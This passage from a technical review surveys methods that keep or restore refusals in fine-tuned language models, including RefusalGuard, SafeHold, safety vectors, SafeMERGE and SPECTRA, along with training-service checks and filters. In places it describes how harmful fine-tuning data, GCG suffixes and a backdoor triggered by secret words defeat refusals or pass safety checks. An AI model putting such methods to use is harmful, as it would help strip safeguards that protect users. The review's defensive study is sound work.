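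L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P(h̃ − h)‖².

This method penalises edits along the refusal directions but not edits at right angles to them. The trainer needs the model's weights and enough harmful and harmless prompts to find the directions.

The researchers varied λ on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before training, the attack success rate was 7%.

| λ | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
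| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.10 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.20 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.50 | 7% | 74.9% |

Most of the protection came with little loss in task performance. Raising λ from 0 to 0.10 lowered attack success by 29 points and the task score by about 1 point. Lowering attack success by the last 5 points reduced the task score by another 2.3 points.

The results on harmless medical data are more relevant to most vendors. After LoRA training on MedQA, attacks succeeded 33–38% of the time and accuracy was 79.2%. With RefusalGuard, attacks succeeded 4–5% of the time and accuracy was 77.5%. Ten harmful training examples raised the LoRA model's attack success rate to about 70% or more, while RefusalGuard's stayed at 2% or less. In that test, RefusalGuard's mathematics accuracy was 9 points lower than LoRA's, a larger gap than on MedQA.

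The method penalises edits only on the task's own training data, so with a medical dataset the penalty never measures what the modules do to harmful requests. The test results suggest that the protection carries over to those requests, but this assumption needs more testing. A vendor could check it directly by measuring the penalised quantity on harmful prompts.

### Sustaining a complete refusal

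Tian and colleagues designed their method, SafeHold, for a training service whose customers may upload harmful data. Before training, the service chooses eight harmful requests and writes one refusal of two sentences. Every weight update then minimises

L = L_data + λ L_anchor + λ_c L_path.

L_data is the ordinary loss on the customer's data. L_anchor is the KL divergence between the current and original models at the first token of the answer to each of the eight requests. L_path is the ordinary loss on the whole refusal. The default weights are λ = 0.6 and λ_c = 1.

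The researchers trained five models with 3 to 8 billion weights on 300 harmful examples, then tested them on three sets of requests for harmful code. The table gives averages over the five models. HumanEval tests whether a model can write correct code.

| | Attack success | Over-refusal | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting models | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
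| SafeHold | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

SafeHold thus lowered the attack success rate by 72 percentage points compared with ordinary LoRA. The best of five rival methods reached 47.4%.

Both safety terms contributed. The attack success rate was 71.9% with only first-token anchoring and 43.3% with only training on the refusal. Combining anchoring with training on just the first token of the refusal gave 61.7%, so the rest of the refusal mattered.

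There are reasons to be cautious about some of the figures. The starting models answered about half of the harmful requests, so SafeHold improved their safety rather than just preserving it. The LoRA models' over-refusal rate is also strange, because they answered almost every harmful request but apparently refused 59% of harmless ones. And the method is sensitive to its settings. On DeepSeek-Coder, average attack success was 34.8% with λ_c = 1, but 69.7% with 0.5 and 59.2% with 2.

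The training data in these experiments was entirely harmful, so the models had no useful task to learn. The HumanEval score shows that they kept their ability to write code, but not that SafeHold would let a model learn law or medicine as well as ordinary training does. The method adds only eight short examples to each update, so trying it takes little extra compute.

### Keeping the model from learning an unwanted trait

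Sometimes the task data teaches the model something unwanted, such as flattery or careless coding. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried inducing the unwanted trait during training by means other than changing the weights, so that training would build less of it into them.

One method, inoculation prompting, is to add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In the 2025 experiment on insecure code, the training did no wider harm when the user in the examples had requested the code for teaching, which suggests why this method might work.

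Trainers can also steer the model's activations during training. One method adds a direction associated with the trait while the model learns, then removes it afterwards. The 2026 persona experiment instead removed the harmful directions throughout training, which prevented misaligned answers.

Prompting requires only control over the training text, while steering requires the weights and a way to find the direction. For both, the vendor must know which trait to avoid. A prompted model might show the trait later if a user writes something similar to the training instruction, so the vendor should test for that. These experiments used data with bad content, so they are weak evidence about whether either technique would preserve refusals during training on harmless medical or legal data.

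### Did the simple methods get a fair trial?

New methods usually look better than simple ones in the papers that introduce them, but researchers rarely tune the simple methods as carefully as their own. The learning rate has such a large effect that, if methods are compared at a single rate, the choice of rate can determine which one looks best.

SafeHold's developers, for example, trained at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the rate at which Zhang and colleagues saw the most damage, and did not compare their method with ordinary LoRA at a lower rate. They ran the competing methods as the original papers describe, but their own default for λ_c was the best of the three values they tested on all five models. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) used a much lower learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁵, but it also gave every defence the same rate and one fixed set of settings.

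*AsFT* reports that two methods based on safety data work well only within a narrow range of learning rates. The paper presents this as a reason to prefer its own method, and it is one for a vendor with little time to tune. But a comparison outside that range would make safety data look worse than it is.

RefusalGuard's tests on harmless data compare it only with LoRA. Future tests should also include LoRA with 1% good safety data, which reduced attack success after MedQA training to 3.3% in the DataRx experiments without lowering accuracy. The RefusalGuard and DataRx results are not directly comparable because the models, tests and accuracy figures differ.

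A fair comparison would give every method the same number of trial runs, use several random seeds (as Fraser and colleagues advise), and compare safety at similar task accuracy. Until someone does this, a vendor has good reason to try gentle training settings and good safety data before more elaborate methods.

### A design for a medical fine-tune

Suppose a vendor wants to fine-tune an open chat model with 8 billion weights to answer clinicians' questions. The following plan combines the simpler methods. Nobody has tested this exact combination, so the numbers are only starting points.

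| Training data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Medical task | 8,000 |
| Refusals of harmful requests, half of them medical | 500 |
| Harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, half of them medical | 500 |
| General conversation | 1,000 |

Clinicians should check the medical safety examples. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) starts from a clinician-validated set and uses software to add examples from a larger pool. In some of the examples, the right answer should be a warning or a follow-up question. The refusals should give reasons, and someone should read all 500 of them.

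*Settings.* The vendor trains a rank-16 LoRA for up to two passes through the data, with a batch size of 64 and a learning-rate warm-up. It tries three learning rates, such as 2 × 10⁻⁵, 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 1 × 10⁻⁴, then repeats the best one with two more random seeds, for a total of five runs.

Two passes through the training data take about 310 steps, so saving a checkpoint every 50 steps gives six or seven per run. At each checkpoint, the vendor measures the loss on held-out medical examples and compares the model with the starting model on 200 harmful requests and 150 harmless requests that resemble them. It also calculates D on the same prompts, because the probabilities can shift before the answers change.

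The vendor stops the run when the loss on held-out medical data has not improved for two checkpoints. It rejects any checkpoint whose refusal rate has fallen, or whose over-refusal rate has risen, by 3 points or more. On 200 requests, a 3-point fall might mean that the model stopped refusing eight requests and started refusing two others. The standard error would then be about 1.6 points, so the rule will sometimes reject a good checkpoint. The run can continue after a single bad checkpoint, because in some experiments the share of harmful answers rose early and fell later.

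The vendor picks the checkpoint with the best medical score among those that pass. If none passes, it should recheck the safety examples and try a lower learning rate. If that fails, it can add the KL penalty, starting with a small λ and raising it until a checkpoint passes. The chosen model then needs a full before-and-after test on new requests, because the vendor has already used the 200 to choose it.

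A legal vendor could use the same plan with legal examples. A training service that accepts data from strangers needs more, because the plan assumes that the task data was supplied in good faith. The service could screen the data, add SafeHold's two terms and test every finished model, but the attacks described above show that none of the training methods reliably stops someone determined to remove the refusals.

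Nearly all of this evidence comes from supervised training on models with 14 billion weights or fewer. Reinforcement learning has no example answers to mix in, so a vendor would instead include harmful and borderline requests among the tasks and reward the model for handling them well. The KL penalty carries over more directly, since many developers already use one to keep the model near its starting point. But they usually calculate it only on the task prompts, and a vendor that wants to protect refusals would have to include harmful requests too.

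## Repairing a finished model and deciding whether to release it

The methods in the previous section work during training. A company that downloads a fine-tuned model, or inherits one whose training data nobody kept, has only the finished checkpoint. If that model refuses less than the model it was fine-tuned from, the company can edit the weights, change the activations while the model runs, or filter its inputs and outputs.

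### Adding a safety vector

The basic edit is a sum:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + α(θ_aligned − θ_reference).

Here θ_tuned is the fine-tuned model, θ_reference is usually its starting model, and θ_aligned is the starting model after some extra safety training. The safety vector, θ_aligned − θ_reference, records how the extra training changed each weight. Adding it to θ_tuned is meant to reproduce the effect of that training without repeating it. All three models must have the same layout and a common ancestor.

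α sets the strength of the repair. Suppose a weight is 0.40 in the reference model, 0.46 in the aligned model and 0.50 in the tuned model. The repair changes the tuned weight to 0.512 with α = 0.2, and to 0.56 with α = 1. Refusals stay weak if α is too small, and the model can lose both its refusals and its skills if α is too large.

Seth and colleagues make θ_aligned by preference-training the starting model on a public dataset of helpful and harmless answers, so their vector reflects some helpfulness training as well as safety training. Each starting model needs this training once, and the resulting vector can then be reused on any of that model's fine-tunes.

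### Merging and steering

The sum above changes every layer by the same rule. SafeMERGE instead measures how closely the changes that fine-tuning made to each layer align with a set of safety-related directions. If the alignment is high, it leaves the layer alone. Otherwise it replaces the layer with a weighted average of the tuned and safety-trained versions, the kind of merge that Thomson Reuters applied to whole models. This is meant to preserve layers that learned the task without harming refusals, although safety and skill may not divide neatly between layers.

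Steering adds a multiple of a refusal direction r to the model's activations while it runs, without changing the weights. This direction is usually the average difference between activations on harmful and harmless requests. The operator can switch steering off at once, but constant steering also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, tried it on five published fine-tunes, and refusals of ordinary harmless instructions rose by an average of 94 percentage points. A version that steers only when it detects a certain kind of request still raised them by 62 points.

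### The SafeTune medical case

In September 2026, Seth and colleagues at Lexsi Labs released SafeTune, a library that contains many of these repairs. It is free for research and audits, but commercial use requires a separate licence. In their medical case, they trained Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors, then tried three repairs. HarmBench and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests, and MedMCQA is a multiple-choice medical exam.

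| Model | HarmBench refusals | AdvBench refusals | MedMCQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% |
| After medical training | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% |
| Safety vector, α = 0.2 | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% |
| RESTA, a variant of the safety vector, α = 0.3 | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% |

Each repair took less than 20 seconds, not counting the training that produced θ_aligned. SafeMERGE did best, but on HarmBench it recovered only about half of the lost refusals. The repaired model failed to refuse 28% of the benchmark's requests, more than twice the starting model's 13%.

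In a separate run, the team added the safety vector at full strength. Refusals dropped to 13.5% and medical accuracy to 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The patch had probably damaged the model too badly for it to answer sensibly or refuse. A vendor therefore has to try several values of α and test the chosen one on new requests.

The medical case includes no over-refusal rates, so some of the model's recovered refusals could reflect a general reluctance to answer. Chhabra and colleagues found that SafeMERGE raised refusals of harmless instructions by 11 to 19 points on their five models. Their models and settings differed from the medical case, so the medical model may not have the same problem.

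A second case shows how a repair can look successful on the wrong test. Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its general refusal rate fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. A weight repair and gentle steering raised the rate to 97.5%, above where it started. On prompts about fair lending, however, 83.3% of the repaired model's answers still justified decisions by traits such as sex or religion, compared with 66.7% for the starting model. The refusal rate on those prompts fell from 8.3% to zero after training and returned to 8.3% after the repair. The fair-lending percentages fit a test of 24 prompts, so the recovery amounts to two refusals.

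### Amplifying the model's own refusal signal

Chhabra and colleagues, who work at Ohio State University, propose a weight edit called SPECTRA that needs no safety-trained copy of the model. They find the starting model's refusal direction r and edit output matrices in one layer of the fine-tuned model:

W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W,

where Π keeps the part of the layer's output that is most active on harmful requests. If the layer would normally output h, it now outputs

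h′ = h + α(rᵀΠh) r.

The edit therefore pushes the model towards refusing in proportion to the refusal signal already present, which should be small for a harmless request. So it can amplify a weakened signal but can't create a missing one. In a medical version of Llama 2, fine-tuning had weakened the signal by only about a quarter.

The team tested SPECTRA on published fine-tunes of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-IT. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair. The GCG attack adds a computer-optimised string of characters to each request. The team optimised new strings against the repaired models.

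| Fine-tuned model | Plain requests | GCG attack | Requests from the model's field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medical | 0% → 0% | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 0% → 0% | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 0% → 0% | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% |
| Gemma 2, medical | 1% → 0% | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Gemma 2, finance | 21% → 0% | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% |

Four of the five models already refused nearly all plain requests, so most of the improvement was in resisting attacks and handling requests from the model's own field. The paper gives no scores for the original starting models, so readers can't tell how much of the improvement restored lost safety and how much was new. The results on field requests are the most convincing because the method used no data from those fields. The general test is weaker evidence because its prompts came from AdvBench, which also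 supplied prompts for finding r. However, the finance version of Llama went from answering 12 of 142 field requests to 10, which could easily be chance.

The repair hardly affected the models' skills. Both medical models kept the same MedMCQA scores, and the largest loss was 5 points, for the finance version of Gemma on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.2 points on average, but the test used ordinary instructions from Alpaca, so it wouldn't reveal a rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

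### Do rankings of defences hold up?

*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) looked at 24 recent methods for preserving or restoring safety. More than 60% of them had been tested only on a combination of datasets that no other method used, so their published scores are not comparable. To demonstrate a common test, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on seven tasks, using harmless data and then data with 5% or 30% harmful examples.

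The safest method depended on the training data. On harmless data, ordinary LoRA and the Vaccine method had attack success rates of 12 to 25%, while Lisa, which periodically returns to safety examples during training, went as high as 39%. But when 30% of the Alpaca data was harmful, Lisa's rate was 18.6% and the other two reached 38.5%. On this evidence, a training service worried about hostile customers might choose Lisa, but a vendor training on harmless data would do better without it.

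Lisa did less well in later comparisons. *SLDR* (2026), which introduces a rival defence, tested Lisa on Llama 3.1 with a sentiment-classification task. Lisa kept harmfulness low, but average task accuracy was 74.2%, compared with 92.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues could have missed such a loss because they measured general knowledge and conversation instead of accuracy on the new task. Seth and colleagues found that Lisa and six other training defences, including AsFT, barely improved on ordinary fine-tuning and didn't carry over between model families.

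Rankings of repairs also depend on how much safety the model has lost. Seth and colleagues compared average refusal rates for the safety vector, retraining with a defence, and unlearning, which trains the finished model to make harmful answers less likely.

| Model and training data | Starting model | After training | Safety vector | Defensive retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
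| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector had the highest rate when the damage was slight and the lowest in the other three cases. These figures come from single runs, and the comparison doesn't include over-refusal. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests when its starting model refused 78% may well have become too cautious to use.

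Changing the judge seems to affect rankings less than changing the model or the data. SLDR's ranking of methods was the same under two judges. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) compares two defensive training methods under five judges, and the same method did better at every strength tested. But the judges' scores for the same answers differed by up to about 11 points, so a rule such as "no more than 5% harmful answers" means little unless it specifies the judge.

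Rankings are less stable when scores are close. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reworded one judge's instructions in 12 ways and ranked six models each time. The safest and least safe models kept their places, but some in the middle swapped. Changing the benchmark can shift a model's rank much more. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) ranked 13 models under different tests and scoring rules, and the three with the least stable ranks were all specialist fine-tunes. One finance model moved across nine rank positions. A buyer choosing a repair should therefore compare two or three candidate repairs on the actual model, using requests from its field, and ignore small differences.

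### Which remedies are open to whom

| Who | What they can access | Remedies | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer with API access | Requests and answers | Input and output filters, system prompt, a demand that the vendor repair the model | Change the model |
| Buyer with the weights | The finished model, and the starting model if it is public | Safety vector, merging, SPECTRA, steering, filters | Repeat the training without the vendor's data |
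| Vendor | Data, training settings and all the weights | Retraining with a defence, or any of the repairs above | Control copies of the weights that customers already have |
| Training service | Customer's data, the training run and usually the hosting | Screening data, adding safety terms to the loss, testing, blocking release, filters | Judge safety in every customer's field |

Seth and colleagues advise anyone who controls the training to consider defensive retraining. They suggest that someone who can edit the weights and has suitable reference models try a low-compute weight repair before SafeLoRA or unlearning. They developed this advice on models they had fine-tuned themselves with one light recipe, and they leave open whether it applies to a third party's model with an unknown history.

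If a vendor hides the starting model, its customers cannot use the safety vector, SafeMERGE or SPECTRA, because all three require it. A buyer who repairs a model also has a version that the vendor has never tested. The licence should permit the change, and the contract should specify who is responsible for the repaired model.

### What training services check before deployment

Some training services test customers' models automatically. According to Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, the company first scans the training data for violence, sexual content, self-harm, and hate or unfairness, and the job fails if it finds too much. After training, the service holds simulated conversations with the model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers in any of those categories is too high. Customers learn which category failed but can't change the thresholds, and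 Microsoft keeps only the verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test with 13 categories, including illicit instructions, harassment and advice that breaks the company's policies. OpenAI blocks a model that misses the pass threshold in any category.

These checks can catch a model that has plainly stopped refusing harmful requests. But both companies use fixed thresholds, so a model could become much less safe than its starting model and still pass. None of Microsoft's four categories clearly covers fraud, malware or drug synthesis, and the SafeTune medical model began to answer requests about making illegal drugs, among other harmful requests. Neither company describes a test for over-refusal or for caution in a customer's own field, and OpenAI tells customers to run their own evaluations as well.

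Someone who wants to evade the check has even better options. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker's dataset can look completely harmless. A model like the one Qi and colleagues trained to respond to three secret words would probably pass many tests of its answers.

A failed check isn't always the customer's fault. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reported that a dataset that had passed earlier now failed with the same settings. Someone replied that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again.

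The checks also cover a shrinking or uncertain share of fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page shows that the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from active existing customers after 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft's document names only GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. Microsoft also offers fine-tuning for open models such as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-32B, but its documents don't make clear whether the same checks apply to them. Microsoft states that it has not evaluated the ready-made models from Hugging Face and Fireworks AI on its platform, so a listing there is not evidence that a model passed a safety test.

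### When a filter is the better answer

An input filter checks each request before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each answer before it reaches the user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the company's free moderation service or a filter that the customer builds. Microsoft can screen requests and answers in real time if the customer has switched on the filter.

A filter is the obvious choice for a buyer who can't change the model. It also suits a vendor that needs protection immediately, or whose product has a few easily recognised risks. The vendor can update a filter without affecting the model's medical or legal skill, but must retest both safety and skill after any edit to the weights.

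Even a good output filter misses some harmful answers and blocks some harmless ones. Suppose that a service receives a million requests a month, 1,000 of them harmful, and that its model answers 28% of the harmful ones. A filter that catches 90% of those 280 answers lets 28 through. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless exchanges, it will interrupt about 5,000 of them a month. More harmful answers could get through in practice, because a disguise that gets a harmful request past the model may also get the answer past the filter.

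A filter doesn't change the model's behaviour, so anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the filter. This makes it of little use to a vendor that publishes its model. A general filter is also unlikely to detect a missing medical warning or a politely worded but discriminatory loan decision, and it can't correct a model that refuses too much. If the model can use tools, the filter has to check its actions as well as its text, because a harmful command can run before the user sees an answer.

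The vendor should decide whether to release the model by testing both the bare model and the complete product against limits it wrote down beforehand. If the limit were a 3-point fall in refusals, the best repair in the SafeTune medical case would fail, because it left the model 15 points below its starting model on HarmBench. A vendor that still had the training data should retrain the model. A vendor without the data could reasonably offer the model as a hosted service behind a filter, provided that the combination passed new tests on general harmful requests, medical requests and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, but it should not publish the weights.
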